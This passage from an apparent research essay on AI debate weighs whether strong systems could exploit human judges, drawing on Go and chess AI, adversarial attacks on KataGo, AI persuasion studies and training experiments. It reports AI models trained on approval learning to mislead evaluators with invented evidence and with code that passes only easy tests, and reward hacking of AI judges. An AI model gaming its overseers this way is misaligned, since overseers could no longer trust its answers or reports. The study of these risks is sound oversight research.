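Extra time also helps only if a judge can make use of it. Someone who glimpses a snake-like spider can look again and count its legs, but a juror who doesn't know why a study needs a control group could think about the study for a week without noticing that it lacks one. When a subject is far beyond a judge's understanding, a careful reading may catch no more than a glance would. This makes the brief-viewing experiments somewhat more relevant to debate than they first appear, although such a judge can still ask questions or decline to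 decide, which the people in those experiments could not.

The small effects may also reflect weak attacks. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people with unlimited time weren't fooled. People may be more robust because their brains reprocess what they see through feedback connections, which the networks lacked, or they may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that such networks can't generate. The later work with robustly trained networks gives the second explanation some support, because a closer match to human vision turned a negligible effect into a very large one. Gaziv and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since their networks are still imperfect models of the brain. But their longest viewing time was 800 milliseconds, so their results don't show which explanation is right for people who have time to think.

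It is likewise unclear whether reasoning protects judges from misleading arguments or whether nobody has yet had a good enough model of judges to attack. An experiment that follows the method Dezfouli and colleagues used could help decide. Researchers would train a model to imitate judges, optimise arguments for wrong answers against it, and then show those arguments to new judges who have plenty of time. *When AI Persuades* (2026) proposes a suitable measure, which is how often people keep trusting a wrong answer when its explanation is designed to mislead them. Skilled human persuaders would also need to argue for the same wrong answers. If the optimised arguments did no better than theirs, the extra capability would have given the attacker no advantage in that setting.

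## Board-game strategies that human experts did not foresee

Most of the people who fell for optimised pictures and rewards had to choose quickly. Professional Go and chess players can think about a single move for many minutes, and they have centuries of theory and access to programs far stronger than any human. If very capable systems have strategies that defeat even careful human judgment, some should have appeared in these games.

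A strategy can be beyond human experts to different degrees. They might never have thought of it but understand it once they see it. They might see it and misjudge it, for example by mistaking a winning move for a blunder. Or they might know that it won and still be unable to understand why.

A debate judge only has to evaluate arguments that others invent, so an unforeseen argument may be harmless, but one that people misjudge could decide the verdict. If people can't understand the argument even afterwards, nobody can warn the next judge or write a rule against it.

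### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played beside a lone white stone elsewhere. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a *Wired* magazine report that commentators couldn't begin to evaluate the move. "It's not a human move," said Fan Hui, the European champion. Google estimates that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it.

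Experts did not foresee the move, but it is less clear that they misjudged it. Fan Hui was puzzled for about ten seconds, then saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. He had spent months helping DeepMind test AlphaGo, which must have made this easier. Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating on the match, called the move creative. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that it changed his mind about whether a machine could be creative.

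In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder, Hassabis (2026), treats the now-legendary move as the signal that AI was ready for real scientific problems. But *stonefight at the goke corral* (2016) points out that the move didn't win the game, since an expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Lee said he never felt that he was leading. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo rated its chances of winning as high from the middle of the game, when the professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. When strong players disagree like this, about the only way to find out who was right is to analyse the game with a stronger program.

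Humans can also play improbable moves. Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

Move 167, later in the second game, is a better example of misjudgment. It seemed to give Lee a chance to recover, and commentators took it for a blatant mistake. But AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty, so a move that gave away points could still be a good one. People could understand such moves once they knew what the program was maximising.

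### AlphaZero's sacrifices and the rules of the opening

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by self-play. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) showed some of AlphaZero's ideas to four of the world's best players, including Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who have both been world champion.

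In one position where White had a bishop to develop, the grandmaster moved it straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used it to attack a knight, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the seemingly wasted bishop move has a purpose. In one of the lines AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points of material for six. White gets better-placed pieces and a vulnerable enemy king in return, and has the better game even without a quick checkmate. The same sacrifice would lose if Black had not pushed the pawn.

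The grandmaster hadn't thought of this plan but called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the calculations. Chess players have long known that provoking a weakness can help, but using the weakness to prepare such a slow sacrifice seemed new.

Schut and colleagues describe another grandmaster's mistake in the 2023 preprint of their study. It is more worrying for debate because the grandmaster had time to think and rejected the right move for a plausible reason. White was behind in material, and AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster rejected this move because Black could answer with a rook move that held on to the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn.

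AlphaZero's play also casts doubt on some traditional opening advice. Players learn from chess books to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety. AlphaZero tends to advance pawns at the edges of the board, sometimes leaves its king in the centre, and gives less weight to material than human players do. Schut and colleagues suspect that such rules bias experts' ideas about what matters in a position.

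*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the program's network, which had trained without human games. AlphaZero apparently rediscovered much of what people knew and weighed it differently, so it didn't show that human theory was mostly wrong.

### Teaching new ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero had and people didn't, and then see whether people could learn them. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores possible lines of play. The network represents each position as thousands of numbers. For a line of play that the search preferred and one that it rejected, the researchers looked for a list of weights *v* such that

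*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*. Here *z*ₜ⁺ stands for the network's numbers in the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ for those in the rejected one. They favoured lists in which most of the weights were zero. Such a list picks out something that the preferred line has more of, and the researchers call it a concept. (If the concept is something AlphaZero wants to avoid, the inequality is reversed.)

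Many of these concepts were already familiar or applied to just one position, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and kept the concept only if the training helped it with new examples. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared patterns in AlphaZero's games with patterns in human games and dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently account for them better than human games did.

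The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in the same puzzles, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
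| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is fairly good evidence of improvement, but weaker than it would be with the published standard error.

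It is also uncertain what the grandmasters learned. The study had no control group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. In their comments on the second set of puzzles, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but misjudged it and chose another.

We can't infer from the experiment how many of AlphaZero's ideas people are unable to understand, because the researchers kept only concepts that another learner could pick up. The 97.6% they eliminated isn't an estimate either, since many of those concepts may have been familiar or useless. These games include many moves that experts did not foresee and some that they misjudged, but no clear case of a winning idea that experts can never understand. The concepts that the grandmasters failed to learn come closest, but the players had seen only four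 examples of each.

### What Go professionals learned

Professional players have had years to study Go programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate their quality.

Professionals' moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves became associated with better play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. Lee Sedol similarly says in Google's *8 years later* (2024) that players around the world have used AlphaGo to look for new moves and ideas.

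A program measured the quality of moves, so a professional who memorised a program's top-rated moves would score well even without understanding them. The timing of the improvement also doesn't prove that AI caused it. Still, the results suggest that professionals learned to do much of what was once beyond them.

This is encouraging for debate if judges can also learn from experience. But the professionals had strong programs to study, and a program used to analyse a game has no incentive to mislead its user. Judges in a debate would depend partly on explanations from a system trying to persuade them.

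### How a bad Go player beats KataGo

AlphaZero's moves surprise people because they are good. They would work against almost any opponent, and AlphaZero doesn't choose them to confuse anyone. An unfamiliar exploit, by contrast, takes advantage of a particular decision-maker's weakness and may be useless against anyone else.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found strategies of this kind by training an adversary program in games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers trained it against easier versions of KataGo first, then against stronger ones as it improved.

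The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game. A few of the adversary's stones were still scattered through territory that KataGo seemed to control. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, but the computer rules KataGo used left them on the board, so KataGo got no points for that territory and lost. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, a setting in which KataGo plays from its network's first suggestions and is still about as good as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

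The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained another adversary, which used a different trick. It got KataGo to form a large group of stones in a loop, which KataGo failed to protect until the adversary was about to capture it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 possibilities before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 1,007 games out of 1,052. Even against an unpatched KataGo that examined ten million possibilities per move, the adversary won 72% of games.

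Both adversaries play Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Their wins over KataGo are therefore good evidence of exploitation, since a program that was simply better than KataGo would beat amateurs too. The loop trick also worked against other superhuman programs without further training.

A human expert learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against one KataGo-based bot. So a strategy can be hard to discover but easy to understand. If exploits of human judges are similar, an opponent who spotted one might be able to explain it, and people could then watch for it.

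But KataGo's failure also lends some support to the objection about shared cognition. KataGo, too, had learned by self-play, so both players in its training games presumably had the same blind spot, and neither learned to exploit it. The weakness did little harm until KataGo played an opponent that had learned differently. If human advocates and jurors likewise share blind spots, centuries of trials could pass without anyone exploiting them.

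The analogy between KataGo and a human judge has limits. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo's network, and the researchers could query the network on any position. A human judge gets tired, changes her mind and can't answer millions of queries.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer tried to fix the problem by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this fix by further training an existing adversary against a December 2023 version of KataGo. The retrained adversary won 65% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 possibilities per move.

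In February 2024, the developer also added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained another adversary, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo now examined 65,536 possibilities per move. This adversary captured a larger, more oblong loop than the original attack had. The researchers also found an unrelated trick in which the adversary gets KataGo to give it two stones.

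The repairs helped. The new attacks won less often than the original attack had against the unrepaired KataGo, and the researchers think the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But KataGo was still vulnerable to variations on a trick that everyone involved had known about for over a year.

Trial judges have a comparable problem with anchoring. A person may handle a trick like the loop better than KataGo, because a person can learn the general idea from an explanation, whereas KataGo had to learn from examples. Judges could protect themselves better against an exploit that resembled a blunder they can learn to check for than against one that resembled a bias they can't switch off.

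### Taking chess advice from liars

In all these games, people were opponents or students. A debate judge is more like a weak player whose advisers disagree and may be lying. Most of AlphaZero's surprises were good moves that looked bad to people, but the danger for this player is a bad move that a deceptive adviser has made look good.

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), proposed testing this with chess programs. Some programs would give advice meant to help the player win, and others would give deceptively bad advice to make the player lose. The player would get advice from one program without knowing which type it was. Miller and colleagues chose chess because it already has superhuman programs, and they suspected that the methods behind those programs could also produce deceptive ones. The paper reports no results.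 The experiment would be useful because researchers could vary the adviser's strength and measure how much its deceptive advice hurt the player.

Members of LessWrong, an online forum, have tried something similar with people. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a weak player faced the chess program Komodo 12 with help from three human advisers, one honest and two deceptive. The player didn't know which adviser was honest. The advisers were meant to be clearly stronger than the computer, and the computer clearly stronger than the player, so that good advice could decide the game.

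One game with one player can't show how well people resist deceptive advice. If the player would beat the computer one time in ten without help, a win proves little, and a loss could be due to the player's own mistakes. Unlike a judge in a debate, the player can also see how earlier suggestions turned out and stop listening to an adviser whose moves keep losing pieces. Asking people to judge a single difficult move, where strong players agree on the answer, would remove this advantage and produce many more results in the same time.

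The human advisers were also limited to tricks that a human had thought of. A program trained to mislead players of a given strength would test the objection better, with the human advisers as a comparison.

### Who decides the winner

The commentators' bafflement at move 37 did not affect the result, because the winner of a game of Go depends only on the rules and the position on the board. Irving and colleagues relied on this when they pointed out that a novice can count the score in a professional game. In a debate, by contrast, the judge's opinion determines the winner. If the commentators had been choosing the winner, AlphaGo might have done better to play a weaker move that they understood.

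Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero looks for the best move against perfect play, whereas human players sometimes choose a slightly worse move because their opponent will find it hard to answer. A debater's best move is whatever the judge will find most convincing, so a system that learns by trying to win might learn to argue for the truth or for a falsehood suited to that judge.

Written rules don't prevent exploitation either, as KataGo's early passes show. The adversary won under the computer rules in positions where most people would say KataGo had played better. But anyone could see from the rules and the final position how it had won, and the researchers fixed this with one restriction on passing. A judge's reasons for finding an argument convincing are much harder to inspect.

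Go players also find out whether their judgment was right. A professional who dismisses a strange move can watch it win, review the game and change her mind. Researchers can give debate judges the same kind of feedback on questions with known answers. But nobody knows in advance the answers to the questions for which people need debate, so a judge who falls for a bad argument on one of them may never find out.

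## How persuasive AI systems are, and by what means

The result of a persuasion experiment depends on what a person ends up believing, as it does in a debate but not in Go. If AI systems already had unrecognised ways of changing people's minds, these experiments would be a good place to look for them.

### Expert humans against AI systems

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell listeners which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

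The human persuaders came from several groups:

- 132 ordinary people recruited online
- 87 winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament
- 56 world championship debaters
- 43 debaters who had also received coaching
- 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers

The experts could prepare in advance, and the best could win £1,000, but the AI systems still moved opinions 6.0 points further than the elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. Among listeners who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

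Human persuaders in the same group differed little in their effects, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and none did better than the AI systems. The studies of lawyers measured differences within the human range, and in this experiment that range was a poor guide to how persuasive a machine could be.

The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI systems still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

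The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people did. Listeners talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They then chose how much of a bonus of only £1 to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

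Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This is reassuring about elections, but a debate judge would normally give a verdict before the effect had time to fade.

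### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI systems' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested AI systems limited to roughly human speed and length. These systems averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

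This tie is some of the best evidence about how the AI systems persuaded people. If they had used a technique beyond human ability, they would probably have kept some of their advantage at human speed, unless the technique needed long messages to work.

The researchers think the AI systems did better because they made more factual claims. Unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and constrained AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

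They didn't vary the number of claims on its own, however, so other things could have contributed. With the AI constrained, listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points each. But listeners also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, and both of those ratings fell by more than 6 points.

It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular listener cares about. Listeners might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. This would be the most worrying explanation for debate, because a debater can make a long list for a false answer too. Some of the AI judges that read arguments from real appeals also tended to favour the side that made more separate arguments.

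The human persuaders were at a disadvantage because they had to type. They couldn't copy and paste, and they couldn't start writing until their partner had replied. Six AI messages of average length come to about 1,800 words, which a lawyer speaking at 150 words a minute could deliver in 12 minutes. A lawyer with a prepared speech could therefore produce as many words as the AI, but couldn't also compose a new answer to each listener in under a second.

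### More persuasive and less accurate

Persuading people by making many claims would be fairly harmless if the claims were true. In three experiments reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 19 AI models tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with an automated fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals.

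The researchers gave the models different instructions about how to persuade. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from psychology did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens sympathetically. Giving a model information about the listener, or training it to use such information, added less than half a point.

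Other experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland gave similar results. Chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

In the *Science* study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with the study's average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

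The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, since a model pushed to produce dozens of facts may run short of true ones. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

Listeners seemed unable to tell when claims were inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (*r* = 0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is some evidence against the theory that people are naturally vigilant against misinformation, although a stranger's claims about public policy are hard to check during a conversation.

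A January 2026 study found that GPT-4o was as effective at strengthening people's belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it, according to a summary by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, on its page about the psychologist *Gordon Pennycook*. The truth seems to have had no advantage when the AI had no opponent, although Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

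### Why voters ignore what a judge must read

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that outside experiments, AI systems probably don't persuade people better than experts do. His best guess is that they are more persuasive overall than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional. He considers the experiments contrived and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects, which we might expect to see if AI systems were more persuasive than experts.

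Part of the difference comes from what he counts as persuasion, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and creating new ideologies, as well as changing someone's mind in conversation. An AI could be poor at most of these and still be very good at arguing in text with someone who is reading, which is the narrower ability that debate mainly depends on.

Linch also cites a case from outside the laboratory, in which researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Its accounts changed minds often enough to rank in the 98th percentile of users. OpenAI's contractors, rating similar arguments by the same model, put it at about the 78th percentile. Some of the forum accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim. This is an ordinary kind of lie, but the models in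 the policy experiments were not instructed to tell such lies, so those experiments may understate how persuasive an unscrupulous system could be.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, is more sceptical about real-world persuasion. He points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections but lost badly. Polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what he would expect if the advertisements had produced a late swing towards the Republicans. He adds that none of the five foreign influence campaigns in OpenAI's first report on such campaigns gained much of an audience.

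The election result is weak evidence about AI in conversation, because an advertisement can't respond to the viewer and many other things affect elections. Chatbots that text voters for campaigns are a closer comparison. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one congressional campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the chatbot. Tadepalli says 10% to 20% of those people stayed for an hour or more, but CBS News attributes that figure to a partner at a political texting firm, who was describing people who reply to such texts in general. The same partner gave a reply rate of 5% to 10% in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026).

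With so few replies, even a very persuasive chatbot would have little effect on an election. Suppose it moved everyone who talked to it by 13.9 points, the average for the AI systems in the first two experiments with human experts. If only 1.7% of the people who got a text talked to it, the average effect on the whole group would be about a quarter of a point. We could learn almost nothing from this small average about how well the chatbot persuaded the people who replied.

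Tadepalli's main explanation is that people in experiments volunteer their attention, whereas voters can ignore a text. If he is right, debate is more like the experiments, because a judge has to read what both debaters write and so lacks the protection that voters may get from ignoring persuasive AI.

His other explanations apply less clearly to a judge. He suspects that people who volunteer for these experiments hold their opinions weakly, and a judge who needs help with a question may have no opinion at all. He also thinks that participants trust the AI by default. A judge has good reason not to, because at least one of two debaters defending opposite answers is wrong. But general distrust may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

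### Conversations without an opponent

Nobody argued for the other side in any of these experiments, so the setup resembled consultancy more than debate. Listeners could raise their own objections, but they had no expert to tell them which of the 37 claims were false. An opposing AI could do that, and could write as fast as the AI it was opposing.

We therefore can't infer from the results how often an AI debater would get away with a false claim. They do suggest that the opponent would have a lot of work to do. If nothing limits how much the debaters write, one could make dozens of claims in a few minutes. The other could answer all of them just as quickly, but the judge would still have to read both sides at human speed.

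In most of the experiments, there is also no right answer. Someone who comes to support a policy after reading some facts about it hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and neither has someone who gives 20 pence to a children's charity. The results show that the AI persuaded people, and the fact-checks show that some of its claims were false. To find out how often it misled people, researchers would need questions with known answers, as in the debates about science fiction stories.

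### A familiar lever, and what the experiments could have missed

The simplest reading of the evidence is that AI systems persuade people in a familiar way, by giving them a lot of information. Human advocates do this too, but they can't type as many relevant facts as quickly. The AI systems lost their advantage when the researchers slowed them down, and several subtler psychological techniques worked less well than facts. On this reading, an AI system could be much more persuasive than a person without using any unfamiliar exploit.

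This is somewhat reassuring, because a judge can notice when a debater makes too many claims to check, and rule-makers can set a limit. But it isn't entirely reassuring about the comparison with courts. If shared cognition includes a limit on how fast people can compose an argument, a debater without that limit could overwhelm a judge using methods everyone recognises.

The experiments are much weaker evidence that unfamiliar exploits don't exist. In the three policy experiments with human experts, the researchers instructed every AI model to persuade by giving information, so it isn't surprising that the models did. The *Science* study used a wider range of instructions, but most came from existing theories of human persuasion. The instruction to be as persuasive as possible left the method open, but a model is unlikely to find a new technique if nobody has trained it on what works.

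Of the two studies, Hackenburg and colleagues' came closest to such training. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, a persuader model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made the open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive and added 1.15 claims per conversation, but lowered the proportion of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

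The extra claims fit the familiar reading, but they may explain only a small part of the improvement from the reward model. Elsewhere in the study, each additional claim went with an increase of about 0.30 points in persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 more claims would add about 0.35 points, leaving nearly 2 points unexplained. Clearer writing or better-chosen facts could account for the rest. The rate may not apply here, though, because the researchers estimated it by comparing different persuasion strategies.

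Choosing among 12 replies is also a weak way to search for exploits, because the persuader has to write an exploit before the reward model can choose it. Suppose the persuader would write a particular exploit once in a million replies. In a conversation of seven turns with 12 candidates each, the chance that it would appear is about 1 in 12,000. Reinforcement learning could change the persuader itself, making successful replies more common and letting the model build on them. In the experiments with altered pictures, a better-guided search turned a negligible effect on people into a very large one, so if a weak search finds no exploit, that isn't strong evidence that none exists.

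There is also a theoretical reason to expect that more searching would make a system more persuasive. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats persuasion through information as a mathematical problem. It proves that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, while accepting a message someone else has found is easy. A system with more computing power might therefore find persuasive combinations of public facts that no human advocate would have found. Each fact could be true and ordinary, and the persuasive effect could still come from a selection of facts that nobody would recognise as a trick.

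Outside researchers can't easily search the conversations for tricks that the original analysis missed. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example transcripts, but the UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow them to share the rest. Many contain personal data, and someone could use transcripts labeled with their effect on listeners to train a more persuasive model. These experiments didn't include such training, which would be a much better test of whether unfamiliar exploits exist.

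## Whether training to win teaches a model to exploit its judge

Few of the AI systems in the persuasion experiments had learned from their own successes and failures, as a debater would. The objection's third premise is that such training would lead debaters to find the weaknesses in human judgment. Other researchers have trained models against judges on questions with known answers, so they can check whether the models learned to be right or only to seem right.

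### How approval takes the place of truth

Training on a judge's verdicts works like RLHF: it pushes a model towards whatever the judge approves of, for good reasons or bad.

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p*, and the judge approves correct answers with probability *s* and wrong ones with probability *f*. The judge's overall approval rate is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If *p* is 70%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 40%, the judge approves 75% of answers. Raising the model's accuracy by 5 percentage points would raise approval by 2.5 points. A turn of phrase that got the judge to accept 50% of wrong answers instead of 40% would raise it by 3 points. On hard questions, the model may learn to use that phrase long before it learns to answer more accurately.

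Such a trick also weakens the incentive to be right. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raises the chance of approval by *s* − *f*, so if the judge comes to approve 80% of wrong answers, the same 5-point gain in accuracy raises the approval rate by only half a point.

A model can learn to exploit its judge without intending to deceive anyone. If a misleading phrase happens to appear in answers that the judge approves, training makes the phrase more common, even if the model has not identified the answers as wrong.

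Lawyers learn from winning and losing too, but much more slowly. A lawyer who tried a case every two weeks for forty years would see about a thousand verdicts, while one of the experiments below used about 51,000 debates in a single training run. The model also gets several attempts at the same question before the same judge, which makes it easier to link a change in wording to a change in approval. Lawyers can't repeat a trial with a different closing speech, and they partly make up for this by imagining how an argument would affect a juror, but their opponents can do the same.

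### Early results

The first large experiment with more persuasive debaters was encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read. Instead of training the debaters, they had a model write up to 16 arguments at each turn, and a second model, which couldn't see the story either, picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, the figures were 78% and 54%.

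Selecting more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This is good evidence that when debaters face an opponent, optimizing for the judge's approval can favor the truth. But choosing among 16 arguments, like choosing among 12 replies in the persuasion experiments, is a weak way to search for flaws in the judge. The debaters could also show the judge verified quotations from the story, and for many questions there is no comparable proof.

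Later results were more mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found less consistent benefits from debate when the judge could see all the text the debaters had. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate improves on consultancy only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

Researchers also began to train debaters. An early attempt didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did improve it in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. The experiment could therefore show that training made debates more informative, but not whether a model trained to win would choose true answers. More recent experiments let the model choose which answer to defend.

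The most direct evidence about people comes from a study in which the models had no opponent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. Collecting human verdicts throughout training was too expensive, so they trained the models on automatic scores meant to imitate those verdicts. They then hired people to evaluate answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

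Training the model made people approve more of its answers, by 6 to 9 percentage points for the stories and 14 points for the programs, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

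They could also look at the story, but had only three minutes for a text that would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with subtle errors about cause and effect. More time would have exposed some of this, particularly the invented evidence.

The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. In a pilot study they had typically tried two or three simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the programmers' tests but failed on harder inputs. Its programs also became less readable and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. This reward made the gap between approval and correctness unusually easy to exploit, but it was a fair imitation of the programmers, since it matched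 their verdicts almost as well as they matched each other's.

Experienced programmers know that a few simple tests prove little, so this weakness was familiar. The new finding is that ordinary training led the model to exploit it without anyone asking for deception. The study doesn't show whether an opponent would have exposed the errors.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this question with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the scores instead of people. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in American school mathematics competitions. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. At first the judge could solve slightly more of the problems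 than the model it was judging, but training soon reversed this.

They compared three conditions:

- In A, a solver, Alice, wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right.
- In AB, a critic, Bob, wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge decided.
- In ABA, Alice could also reply to Bob.

The same model played both roles. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if Alice got six votes, her score was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. These scores didn't depend on the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure how well Alice and the judge were doing. For comparison, they also trained a model directly on the correct answers.

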